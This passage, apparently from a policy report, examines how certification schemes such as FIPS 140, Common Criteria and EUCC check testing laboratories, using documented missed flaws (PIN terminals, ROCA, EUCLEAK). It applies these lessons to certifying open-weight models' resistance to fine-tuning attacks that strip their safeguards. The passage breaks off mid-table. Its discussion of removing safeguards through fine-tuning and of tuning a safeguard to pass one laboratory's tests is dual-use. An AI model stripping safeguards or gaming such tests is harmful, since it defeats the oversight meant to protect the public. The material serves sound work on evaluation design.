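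A points rule might work better for open-weight models than for cryptographic hardware, because anyone can download a certified model and show that a pass was wrong by breaking the model within the budget. It would be unfair to penalize a laboratory for missing an attack nobody had thought of, so points could be limited to attacks that were public when the laboratory wrote its report, or that combine known techniques in an obvious way. Someone would have to judge what was obvious, and laboratories would certainly dispute those judgments.

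The practice of correcting a product and returning it to the same laboratory would need more care for fine-tuning resistance. Fixing a module's failure to erase a key improves the module, but a developer who adjusts a safeguard until one laboratory's attacks stop working may have done nothing more than block those attacks, as the TamperBench experiment with Booster showed. A certification body could send the revised model to a different laboratory or require new attacks for each resubmission.

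All of this takes examiners who know the subject, and even the CMVP, which dates from 1995, doesn't have enough of them. In March 2026, NVLAP and the CMVP stopped accepting new laboratories into the program, including any that had applied since January 2025. NIST's *Pause in Acceptance of Accreditation Applications for NVLAP CST LAP* (2026) attributes the decision to a lack of CMVP resources to assess applicants in time, and gives no date for reopening. A program for fine-tuning laboratories would probably have more trouble finding examiners, because it would need people who can break new safeguards, whom AI developers and the laboratories would also be trying to hire.

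## How Common Criteria laboratories show they can attack

Common Criteria laboratories are the closest existing counterpart to a laboratory that tests fine-tuning resistance, because their most demanding evaluations require them to attack the product, and to devise new attacks when the known ones don't suit it. They also check products against written requirements, which is most of what FIPS 140 testers do.

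Common Criteria is an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, electronic passports and the chips in bank cards. The developer states what the product protects and against which threats, and the laboratory checks these claims. Part of its work is a vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), which has five levels. The last column of the table shows how the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), the law that established the EUCC scheme, groups these levels.

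| AVA_VAN level | Attack potential the product must resist | EUCC assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | Substantial |
| 2 | Basic | Substantial |
| 3 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
| 4 | Moderate | High |
| 5 | High | High |

Levels 1 and 2 assume the same attacker, but level 2 requires more work. At level 1 the laboratory mainly searches public sources for known weaknesses, and at level 2 it also analyzes the design. From level 3 up, it also studies the source code or the detailed chip design.

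### How an attack gets its score

Attack potential is a score for the effort an attack needs. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the points for smartcards in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The Commission had not yet adopted this version when ENISA published it, but the version history lists only small changes from the version named in the regulation.

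In this table, the number before each slash is for finding the attack and the number after it is for repeating it.

| Factor | Points for finding / repeating |
|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, several kinds of expert 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5 |
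| Copies of the product needed | Under 10: 0/0, under 30: 1/2, under 100: 2/4, over 100: 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialized 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several kinds of bespoke 7/8 |

Finding an attack includes creating it and showing that it works. The result is a script, meaning step-by-step instructions. The points for repeating assume that a different attacker follows this script on another copy of the product. The evaluator adds the two scores together and looks up the total:

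| Attack potential the product resists | Lowest total needed |
|---|---|
| High | 31 |
| Moderate | 25 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21 |
| Basic | 16 |

A total below 16 earns no rating. The easiest attack the laboratory finds determines the result, and to pass at level 5, a product must have no known attack that scores below 31. The lowest score is similar to a model's least removal cost, but measured in points instead of dollars. Like that cost, it doesn't account for attacks the laboratory missed, so a weak laboratory will tend to rate products too highly.

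The Common Criteria definitions of expertise would suit fine-tuning attacks well. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust its settings as a manual describes, while an expert can implement a newly published attack or devise one. Someone who reruns a published fine-tuning attack for more steps would count as proficient, and the people who designed a new attack on TAR would count as experts.

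Scoring still involves much judgment. Evaluators often estimate the effort of repeating an attack instead of doing it. They may also extrapolate the time a long attack would take, but only from measurements, since ENISA rules out "intuition and success by chance" as grounds. The score has to reflect the difficulty for people outside the laboratory, so a team can't rate an attack as easy just because it has a good private tool. The developer can challenge the result, and the certification body decides if the developer and the laboratory can't agree.

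### A laser attack on a chip

In one of ENISA's examples, the attacker shines a laser at a vulnerable chip at the right moment to cause an error, such as one that lets them skip a login check. The chip is bare or in a simple package that chemicals can dissolve.

| Factor | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 |
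| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Copies needed | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 |
| **Total** | **8** | **10** |

The total is 18, so the chip resists only attackers with basic attack potential. It could pass at level 1 or 2 if the laboratory found no easier attack.

ENISA then rates the same attack on the same chip in two packages that are harder to open. One package adds 3 points, for a total of 21, and the other adds 6, for a total of 24. Both totals are in the Enhanced-Basic band, which is enough for level 3, but the second is one point short of level 4. If finding the attack had taken just over a month instead of just under, the second total would have been 26, and this attack would not have kept the chip from level 4. Developers have good reason to argue about an evaluator's estimate when such a small difference can change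 the result.

### Rating a fine-tuning attack

Suppose an expert spends three weeks designing an attack on the safeguard of a small open-weight model, using one high-end graphics card, and publishes the code. Someone with no special skill downloads it and runs it overnight. On the smartcard scale, the attack would score as follows:

| Factor | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
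| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Copies needed | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 |
| **Total** | **9** | **5** |

The total of 14 is too low for any rating, and even that may be too high. ENISA generally gives no points for repeating an attack that has already exposed a secret key shared by every card, because the script can include the key. Similarly, someone who has removed a model's safeguard can publish the altered weights so that nobody else has to run the attack, which would reduce the score to 9.

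If repeating an attack never earns points, the scale can hardly distinguish one open-weight model from another. An attack that took several kinds of expert more than four months (6 points, under an exceptional rule) on standard equipment would score only 14, so a safeguard that lasted half a year would get the same "no rating" as one that fell in an afternoon. That may fairly reflect how well either protects the public once the altered weights are online. But a developer choosing between safeguards needs to know which is harder to break, so a scheme for AI models would need its own points and bands. Common Criteria allows for this, and the smartcard table itself replaces a more general one.

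A smartcard attack may destroy many chips before it succeeds, and needing more than 100 of them adds 9 points. This factor for copies would be useless for models, because an attacker who ruins one can restore the original file for free. A factor for training data might be more useful, since an attack that needs rare or restricted text is harder to carry out than one that uses public text.

Equipment could distort a rating more than any other factor. ENISA classes equipment mainly by purchase price, with anything up to €10,000 counting as standard and anything over €200,000 as bespoke. Suppose an attack needs a server that costs €250,000 to buy but €25 an hour to rent, so a ten-hour run costs €250. If the evaluator classes the server as bespoke, the 14-point attack rises to 22 points, and ENISA adds that bespoke equipment should lead to at least a moderate attack potential. The model would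 go from no rating to Moderate, even though the attack costs only €250. ENISA lets evaluators reconsider the class when an attacker can rent the equipment, but renting is so common for fine-tuning that the rental price should be the starting point.

Elapsed time has a similar problem. Trying 40 combinations of settings for 12 hours each takes 20 days on one machine and scores 3 points. On 40 rented machines it takes half a day and scores 1 point, although the rental bill is about the same.

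Scoring the two stages separately would still be useful. In a search through 40 combinations of settings, like the one in TamperBench, finding the attack takes the whole search, while repeating it takes only the best run. A certificate could state the effort for each stage, which would be clearer than a single budget that may or may not include the search.

Smartcard laboratories also have a way to rate attacks that rely on privileged access. A developer may lend them an "open sample", such as a chip that lets them run their own test programs without some of the usual protections. The evaluator rates the attack once as an outsider would have to do it and once as the laboratory did it. The second rating includes up to 9 extra points for how hard the sample would be to obtain, and the lower total normally counts. A laboratory testing fine-tuning resistance could ask for the model as it was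 before the developer added the safeguard. If the developer had already released that version, it would add no points, because any attacker could use it.

### What a smartcard laboratory must be able to do

ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) describes the skills and equipment a laboratory needs. Its evaluators must know the standard attacks, be able to adapt and combine them for a particular chip, and be able "in principle" to come up with new ones. The wording is firmer for software running on an already certified chip, where the evaluator must develop new attacks or modify standard ones to suit the product.

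Evaluators need a broad background that includes semiconductor physics, chip layout, cryptography and probability theory, and they must be able to read the chip's source code and write their own test software. People who understand why a protection works are more likely to see how to get around it.

For chip evaluations, the laboratory must have unlimited access to the tools and own most of them. Evaluators operate the standard and specialized equipment themselves. For bespoke machines, such as a focused ion beam that can cut and rewire a circuit, they may rely on trained operators but must know enough to direct them. ENISA notes that evaluators may use such a machine in ways its operators don't expect.

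Unlimited access to computing would matter more to a fine-tuning laboratory than owning the machines, because a laboratory paid a fixed fee would otherwise have a reason to ration its computing. Owning the machines could still help by making a developer's unreleased weights easier to secure.

ENISA's guide to attack potential also gives a rough standard of effort, which ISO/IEC 17025 lacks. Testing a new chip from scratch at level 5 should take about three person-months, in addition to the vulnerability analysis. The laboratory can depart from this figure but must justify doing so to the certification body. If a developer disputes an estimate and the laboratory runs more tests, that time doesn't count towards the original workload, so the dispute doesn't reduce the time available for other attacks. A similar rule for fine-tuning would have to specify computing as well as staff time.

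An assessor can check that the laser works and that the staff know the published attacks, but none of these requirements includes a way to measure inventiveness.

### Who keeps the attack list current

The smartcard guide describes nine groups of attacks, including physical tampering, side-channel attacks and attacks on random-number generators. According to ENISA, the experts who compiled these attacks came from chip and card makers, operating-system suppliers, testing laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. Much of the work predates EUCC and comes from a European working group on hardware attacks.

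Manufacturers know their products best, so it makes sense to include them. They also have an interest in keeping awkward attacks off the list or arguing for high scores, which is probably why it helps to have laboratories and certification bodies in the same group. A list of fine-tuning attacks would need a similar mix, plus academics, because they publish many of the attacks.

Laboratories must consider at least the listed attacks, but they don't have to carry out every one. For each product, the laboratory selects the relevant attacks in agreement with the certification body. ENISA stresses that the list is incomplete and encourages laboratories to look for new attacks and variants.

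The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, made up of representatives of the member states' authorities, endorses each new version, ENISA publishes it, and the Commission makes it binding by amending the regulation. A list of fine-tuning attacks would need a faster process, perhaps one that lets the certification body add an attack within days of its publication.

An attack's score can fall as the attack becomes established. At first the score includes the time and expertise that went into developing the new type of attack. The certification body later sets a date after which this effort no longer counts, and all laboratories in the scheme apply the same date. An unchanged product could therefore earn a certificate one year and fail the next. The same would happen to an AI model whenever someone published working code for an attack on its kind of safeguard.

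The published guide only outlines each attack. Laboratories get the details, and examples of how to score them, from the certification bodies. When a certification body reports a new vulnerability to the national authority, the European Commission's regulation requires the report to leave out how to exploit the vulnerability. The scoring system suggests a reason for withholding these details, since a published script can remove most of the time and skill that an attack requires, and millions of vulnerable cards may already be in use.

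Keeping the list of fine-tuning attacks secret would make it harder for developers to tune a safeguard against the exact attacks in the test, as happened with Booster in the TamperBench experiment. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the list was any good, and attackers can already read most of the relevant research. A sensible compromise might be to publish the types of attack and keep the exact settings and data private until the test is over.

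### Accreditation, then authorization

Under EUCC, accreditation is enough for certificates at level "substantial", but for "high" the laboratory also needs authorization from the national cybersecurity certification authority.

Laboratories are accredited under ISO/IEC 17025. Because that standard covers many kinds of testing, ENISA's *Accreditation of ITSEFs for EUCC* (2025) adds interpretations and requirements specific to the EUCC scheme. ISO/IEC TS 23532-1 (ISO, 2021) adapts the standard to Common Criteria laboratories worldwide. Its impartiality rules include a ban on evaluators assessing security requirements that they helped to write.

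*Practical aspects on the implementation of the EUCC State-of-the-Art documents* (Porres, 2024) describes how Spain's accreditation body applies these rules. Assessors look at evaluators' knowledge, skills, experience, education and effectiveness. They check that the laboratory has a security manual, isolated networks and a person responsible for security. Their report must list the technologies and evaluation techniques in which the laboratory has proved its competence. The rules also encourage the accreditation body to use technical experts whom the national authority would accept, so the laboratory doesn't have to prove the same things twice.

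To be authorized, the laboratory must show that it can test resistance to state-of-the-art attacks by people with "significant skills and resources". The authority names the product categories that the authorization covers. The authorization can't last longer than the accreditation, and the authority must withdraw it if the laboratory no longer meets the conditions.

The regulation also limits which products can get a certificate at levels 4 and 5. They normally have to belong to a category with agreed evaluation methods, such as smartcards, or fall under one of a few listed sets of security requirements. For anything else, the national authority has to approve an exception and the proposed method. The lists contain no category for AI models. The restriction is sensible to copy, because a strong claim of fine-tuning resistance means little if nobody has agreed on how to test it.

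### Pilot evaluations and peer assessment

Before authorizing a laboratory, the national authority must at least hold structured interviews and review one pilot evaluation. The pilot shows more than the interviews because reviewers see how the staff chose their attacks, what they did when an attack failed, and how they scored the results.

But the regulation doesn't require the pilot product to have weaknesses that the examiner already knows about, as the FIPS 140 proficiency artifact has. If the laboratory finds nothing, experienced reviewers may notice an obvious omission in its records, but they probably won't notice that it missed an attack they hadn't thought of themselves. An authority that examined a fine-tuning laboratory this way could improve the pilot by choosing a model it already knew how to break.

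A laboratory doesn't need another pilot to renew its authorization, and the authority may accept evidence from earlier authorizations or similar schemes. These rules save money for a laboratory that evaluates chips all the time, but it would be risky to apply them to a small team that tests fine-tuning resistance, because its best attackers might have left since the pilot.

Certification bodies that issue certificates at level "high" must undergo a peer assessment at least every five years. The assessment team includes at least two experts from certification bodies in other member states. When the assessment covers a specialized category such as smartcards, the team also visits the laboratories and interviews their evaluators about specific attacks. It analyzes at least two product evaluations at level "high".

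The European Commission requires the certification body under assessment to list the products from which the team chooses. The list must cover the body's full range and, for a specialized category, include at least one product from each laboratory concerned, but the body could still leave out its weakest work. For fine-tuning resistance tests, the assessors should choose from all of the laboratory's jobs, including those with an "inconclusive" result.

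National authorities must also sample at least 4% of certificates each year for additional review. Under the regulation, the original laboratory does the reassessment and reuses earlier results that still apply. This could catch a product that new attacks have made vulnerable, but it is a poor way to catch a weakness the laboratory missed through lack of skill, since the same people may well miss it again. A different laboratory would be a better check for products that should not have passed.

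### Proving skill without an attack list

Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, describe how their laboratory at the National Institute of Telecommunications in Warsaw prepared for authorization without an agreed list of attacks. The laboratory opened in 2019 and gained accreditation in 2021. It then had to show that it could evaluate software at level 5, using a program that authorizes electronic signatures on a server.

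Andrukiewicz and Krawiec found no commonly recognized source of attack methods for such software. The laboratory therefore designed its own tests and calculated their attack potential to prove that they were demanding enough. In one test, the evaluators built a fake version of the component that sends requests to the signing program. They scored it with points from CSPN, a French certification scheme:

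| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| More than a month of work | 7 |
| Several kinds of expert | 8 |
| Critical knowledge, from reviewing the source code | 11 |
| Easy access to the product | 1 |
| Specialized software | 2 |
| **Total** | **29** |

Under CSPN, any total over 25 is "very high". On the smartcard scale, 29 points would be only "Moderate", but the two schemes assign points differently, so their totals aren't comparable.

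A score like this is good evidence that the laboratory can do difficult work, but weaker evidence that the product is secure. Attack potential normally rates a weakness, and a low score is bad for the developer, but here the laboratory used it to rate its own test, so a high score made the laboratory look good. A demanding test isn't necessarily a good one. More than a third of the points came from reviewing the source code, and without them the total would have been 18. The evaluators could still have missed an easier attack.

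Fine-tuning laboratories would be in much the same position, since they also have no standard set of attacks. An examiner who rewarded high scores would encourage them to make their attacks complicated. It would be better to test how little effort they need to break a model that the examiner already knows is weak.

The Polish laboratory also found that accreditation at the time lacked adequate requirements for protecting products and results during an evaluation. It obtained a separate information security certificate in 2023. A fine-tuning laboratory that receives weights before release would need similar protection, because a leak could not be reversed.

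### The American points system

The United States relies more on frequent supervision of ordinary work. NVLAP accredits the laboratories, and the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) is the certification body. *NVLAP Common Criteria Testing* (Leaman, 2014) describes NIAP as a partnership between NIST and the National Security Agency.

Every American laboratory has the same scope, which covers the tests written into NIAP-approved requirements for particular kinds of product and the lowest general assurance package in Common Criteria. That package includes vulnerability analysis only at level 1. American accreditation is therefore weaker evidence that a laboratory can invent an attack than European authorization is.

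An applicant goes through a document review and a site visit, then evaluates a commercial product under NIAP's supervision as its proficiency test. To pass, the laboratory must reach accurate verdicts, show that its staff understand the required tests, and keep proper records. Neither the laboratory nor its parent company may act as a consultant on the product. As in a European pilot evaluation, the examiners don't have to know the product's weaknesses beforehand.

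Accredited laboratories must keep completing such evaluations. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-107-2018* (2018) raised the minimum from one every two years to one a year. It also introduced penalty points, modeled on those for driving offenses:

| Points | Deficiency | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Program management | An out-of-date project schedule |
| 3 | Technicality | Missing documents or an incomplete report |
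| 5 | Nonconformity | A security-related issue or an inaccurate description of the product |

A laboratory that reaches 12 points within its two-year accreditation period loses its accreditation for Common Criteria testing until it meets the terms for lifting the suspension. NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* (2013), last updated in April 2025, still gives the same limit and yearly requirement.

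A laboratory keeps its accreditation after two security-related errors (10 points) but is suspended after a third (15 points). Four incomplete reports (12 points) also lead to suspension, so a laboratory can lose its accreditation over paperwork alone, as it can under FIPS 140.

The limit also does not depend on how many evaluations the laboratory completes, another weakness it shares with the FIPS 140 system. A points system for fine-tuning laboratories should therefore also report the number of models tested.

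A Common Criteria laboratory's points expire when the two-year period ends, whereas FIPS 140 points now count over a rolling period. A Common Criteria laboratory could therefore make two security-related errors in the last month of one period and two more in the first month of the next without reaching the limit in either.

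## Why an accredited laboratory can still miss attacks

A laboratory can do well in every examination described so far and still miss an attack that an outsider later finds. There are three possible causes:

- The attack was unknown when the laboratory tested the product, and nobody had published anything close to it.
- The laboratory lacked the skill to find the attack, although other people could have found it with the methods of the time.
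- The laboratory had the skill but didn't use it, perhaps because it stopped early or didn't want to upset its client.

A better competence check helps only if the laboratory missed an attack because its staff lacked skill. If the attack was not yet known, the remedy is to test again as methods improve. Changing the laboratory's incentives helps if the staff had the skill but didn't use it. The laboratory's report records only failed attacks, so evidence about why it missed an attack has to come from elsewhere, such as when the method was first published or how the same staff behave when someone else pays them.

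### Three documented misses

*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) describes successful attacks on two approved card payment terminals. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues) disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated encryption keys. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports a flaw in how Infineon chips sign messages.

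| | PIN terminals | ROCA | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 2008 | 2017 | 2024 |
| What had passed | Two terminals under Visa's scheme, one of them also under a British banking scheme | Key-generation code in products with Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates | Signature code, in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5 |
| How long the flaw stood | Probably a few years | At least 5 years | About 14 years |
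| What the attack needs | A paperclip or needle and a few minutes | The public key and a lot of computing | A few minutes of measurements and about €10,000 of equipment |

The terminals are the clearest case. Under Visa's rules, a terminal could pass if defeating its tamper detection cost more than $25,000, or if planting a PIN-stealing bug would cost more than that, take more than ten hours or set off the detection. Drimer and colleagues bought terminals online for less than $20 each and found that the customer's card details and PIN traveled unencrypted along a single wire. On one model, they could reach the wire with a bent paperclip, through a hole in a compartment that users can open. On the other, they drilled a hole less than a millimeter wide and pushed in a needle. They repeated the first attack in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and captured a journalist's card details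 and PIN.

This kind of attack was already known. The rules mentioned PIN-stealing bugs, and an earlier survey, written with help from engineers at one of the manufacturers, had described the same kinds of weakness. So the laboratories either lacked skill or didn't use it. It's hard to tell which, because APACS, the British banks' trade association, kept the evaluation reports secret and refused to name the laboratories. An examiner could have detected a lack of skill by giving the laboratories a terminal with an exposed wire, but a laboratory that was being lenient with a client would have found that wire and still missed the one in the client's terminal.

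The laboratories may also have faced an impossible standard. Drimer and colleagues suggest that a thin circuit hidden in the card slot would defeat any cheap, compact terminal, although they hadn't built one. A laboratory that accepted this would have had to fail every such terminal, which is difficult for a business that depends on manufacturers. Laboratories that test fine-tuning resistance could face the same pressure, because nearly every safeguard that outsiders have tested has failed.

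### ROCA and the remainder test

An RSA key is secure only if nobody can guess the two large prime numbers behind it. To generate primes quickly, Infineon's code built each one from a formula:

> p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is a fixed product of small primes, so only k and a vary. Each prime in a 512-bit key is 256 bits long, but k and a together supply only 99 bits of randomness. The attack guesses part of the unknown information and calculates the rest with an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1996. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most 100 years on one processor, and half that on average. The work is easy to divide, so 600 processors would need about a month on average.

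Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* presents this as an unknown attack. It says that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified the function, and that nobody knew of a mathematical weakness or found one during certification. Infineon has an interest in this explanation, but it's partly right. Applying Coppersmith's algorithm directly would have taken far too many guesses, and the new idea of replacing M with a smaller divisor of M made the search practical. Ansper's (2017) slides about the flaw also point out that certification doesn't promise security against every threat.

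However, a laboratory could have found the warning sign with an afternoon's check. Nemec and colleagues had neither the source code nor the compiled code, and started from an odd pattern in the remainders when they divided the keys and primes by small numbers. In the formula, M is a multiple of 11, and every power of 65537 leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, so Infineon's primes always did too. Ordinary large primes leave every remainder from 1 to 10 about equally often. The chance that the 20 primes in ten ordinary keys would all leave 1 or 10 is about one in 95 trillion.

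In 2013, Bernstein et al. used Coppersmith-style attacks to break keys from government smart cards that had supposedly passed strict certifications. This precedent gave laboratories that later evaluated Infineon's code more reason to examine the keys themselves.

Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, offer some evidence about skill. The discoverers announced the ROCA flaw in October 2017 but held back their method. Their research group, CRoCS, promised in its notice, *Public disclosure*, to release the method two weeks later. Bernstein and Lange reconstructed the attack from this limited disclosure and present their work as a case study in how quickly someone can develop an attack. Their task was easier than the original discovery because they knew that a flaw existed and roughly where to look. They are also leading cryptographers, so a typical laboratory might not have managed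 it.

A better competence check would probably have helped. An examiner could have supplied a key generator with a similar bias, and any laboratory that missed the bias would have learned to test for it. Finding the full attack is a lot to ask of a laboratory, but the laboratory could have reported the unexplained pattern and left Infineon to justify it. A fine-tuning laboratory should do the same if, for example, a model's hazardous knowledge starts to return during an attack that falls just short of the threshold.

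### EUCLEAK and the 80 evaluations

Each time an Infineon chip makes an elliptic-curve signature, it uses a fresh secret number and calculates that number's inverse. The time this takes depends slightly on the number. The chip multiplies the secret number by a random one to disguise it, but the random number is too small to hide it. As a result, someone who opens the device and records the chip's electromagnetic signals for a few minutes can later work out the signing key and clone the device.

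There is good evidence that the attack was new. Roche knew of no earlier attack on this version of the calculation, and some cryptographers had considered this version safe, although others had broken a closely related one. The project took two years, with long pauses. Roche reached a negative conclusion in 2023, closed the project, and reopened it in 2024.

But this flaw also had a visible warning sign. Roche noticed early on that the operation didn't always take the same time, which was surprising for such a sensitive step. Cryptographers had known since about 2001 that a few leaked bits from several of these secret numbers can be enough to recover the key. Working out how Infineon's code operated took much of the effort, and evaluators could have skipped much of this work, since Roche says that they see the source code. (Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon submitted its RSA code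 for certification only in compiled form, so evaluators may not always have had this advantage.)

These passes were false by the scheme's own standard. On the smartcard scale, EUCLEAK would score about 22 points:

| Factor | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge and copies | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 |
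| **Total** | **13** | **9** |

Even a generous estimate that assumes several kinds of expert and a slower repeat comes to only 28. A chip at level 5 must have no known attack below 31.

The 80 evaluations that missed the flaw probably reflect one shared blind spot more than 80 separate failures. If each had an independent 5% chance of catching the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be under 2%. The evaluations covered related chips with much the same code, so evaluators may have had little reason to look again at a part that had already passed.

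It's less clear that a better competence check would have caught EUCLEAK. A sample chip with uneven timing would have shown whether evaluators notice it, but turning it into a working attack might still have taken longer than the three person-months that ENISA expects for a new chip. The task was much easier to define after publication, and *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group took on a request to reproduce the attack in late 2024. An unpatched chip could now serve as a known-answer sample, but it would only test whether evaluators can repeat EUCLEAK.

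### When the tested company pays

The terminals led Drimer and colleagues to an argument that Ross Anderson, one of the three, had been making for years:

1. The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and pays it.
2. The manufacturer wants a certificate with as little trouble and expense as possible, so it prefers a cheap and lenient laboratory.
3. Laboratories compete for this work, so strict ones lose business to lenient ones.
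4. The agencies that license laboratories rarely punish leniency, because withdrawing a license could undermine confidence in the scheme or send work abroad.
5. Laboratories therefore become more lenient over time.

The first premise is true of most product certification, but the second depends on who suffers when a product fails. Banks often blamed cardholders for fraud, so neither the banks nor the terminal makers had much reason to want a strict test. A manufacturer that expected to pay for the damage might well prefer a strict laboratory. The developer of an open-weight model is more like the terminal maker, because other people would suffer most of the harm from a removed safeguard.

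The third premise requires manufacturers to know which laboratories are lenient, which seems likely in a small market where the same companies return every year. The fourth premise was an impression from 2008, when the agencies appeared never to have withdrawn a license. American programs now have points systems that can lead to suspension, but that doesn't show that suspensions happen.

A laboratory can miss attacks without anyone lying. If it stops searching after the agreed minimum, it has done nothing improper, and the client is happy.

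GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that then oversaw Common Criteria certification in the United Kingdom, replied that a certification body is directly involved in maintaining the quality of each evaluation, which would "counter any tendency for such a 'race to the bottom'". It said the terminal had been through a Common Criteria "evaluation" but not "certification", so no certification body had supervised the work. APACS itself had approved the terminal, based on a secret report. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and said that tampering was harder than the team claimed. According to the University of Cambridge page on the study, Ingenico, which made one of the terminals, did not reply.

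GCHQ's reply is fair about the terminals, since the certification system never examined them and their flaws aren't evidence against it. Drimer and colleagues answer that GCHQ should have stopped companies from using the Common Criteria name for unsupervised evaluations. But products vulnerable to ROCA and EUCLEAK passed full certification. Reviews and the threat of suspension discourage careless reports, but as under FIPS 140, they can't easily reveal an attack that nobody tried.

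### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit each year. A plant normally hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in its air and water. Auditors already faced competence checks. Members of each audit team needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified the team every two years and could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports.

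The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
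- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

The other 240 plants kept the usual arrangement. Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of these plants without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of the plants' airborne particle readings as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit.

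The table compares auditors' readings with repeat checks across all the main pollutants.

| Difference between auditors' readings and repeat checks | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings within the legal limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Extra readings just below the limit | 27 percentage points | 9 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

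The new arrangement therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group about six months after the last audits, mainly because the worst polluters had cut their emissions, but the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

Lack of skill can't explain most of the false reports. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two arrangements and found they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one. The firms knew how to measure pollution and did it more honestly when the plant wasn't their customer. The usual price was also well below the estimated cost of a proper audit, so many auditors probably never took all the readings.

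The same-firm evidence is weaker on one measure. After accounting for actual pollution, the estimated improvement within firms was 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed plant got all of them. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect. But the researchers didn't randomize its timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

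The Gujarat audits are strong evidence that competent people can produce bad reports when the tested company pays them. They are weaker evidence of how large the problem is in fine-tuning tests. An auditor who invents a reading knows how to take a real one, and another team can repeat the measurement and get roughly the right answer. A fine-tuning laboratory can report every run truthfully and still miss an attack because it searched too little, and a second laboratory might miss the same attack. Even with better incentives, a laboratory will miss an attack that nobody on its staff has thought of.

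A certification body could still copy most of the design. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the certification body would pick a laboratory at random from those with the right scope. The fee would cover both computing and staff time. A second laboratory would then attack a random fifth of the models that passed and earn a bonus for any attack that worked within the budget.

### Counting the passes that later break

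Another way to judge a laboratory is to see what happens to the products it passes:

> later-break rate = passes that someone later broke within the certified budget ÷ all passes

A break should count against the laboratory only if it meets every term of the certificate, with the attack's cost calculated at the prices of the original test. If an attack cost $8,000 at the time of the test and computing later gets 40% cheaper, the attack will cost $4,800, which is within the hypothetical certificate's $5,000 budget. The public should be told that the attack is now within budget, but the laboratory made no mistake.

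This measure has a big advantage over a proficiency test because it uses real products and nobody needs to know the answer in advance. It also covers all three causes of a miss. The certification body could partly distinguish these causes by reporting breaks that used methods public at the time of the test separately from breaks that needed something new. The line between the two can be blurry. ROCA, for example, combined a 1996 algorithm with a new shortcut.

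EUCLEAK shows how suddenly the later-break rate can change. Roche counted 77 certification reports for the affected chip families between 2010 and 2024. Counting only attacks on the signature code, the rate was 0 out of 77 the day before publication and, if Roche is right that every version of the code was vulnerable, 77 out of 77 the day after. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that every version was vulnerable. The figures describe one manufacturer's chips, but the record of a laboratory that had tested many of them would have changed just as suddenly. It would be sensible to report the number of separate flaws as well as the number of broken certificates.

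The delay also varied widely. A certificate from 2010 looked sound for 14 years, while one from early 2024 lasted only months. Suppose outsiders break half of the remaining false passes each year. They will have broken 29% after six months and 75% after two years. A new laboratory would then look better than an old one just because its passes are newer. Comparisons between laboratories should therefore count only the passes broken within a fixed time of being issued, such as one year.

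Uneven scrutiny is harder to fix. Drimer and colleagues counted more than 200 types of terminal on sale in Europe and described their own study as the first open evaluation of any of them. Almost any laboratory would have had a perfect record under those conditions. Scrutiny can even reverse a ranking:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
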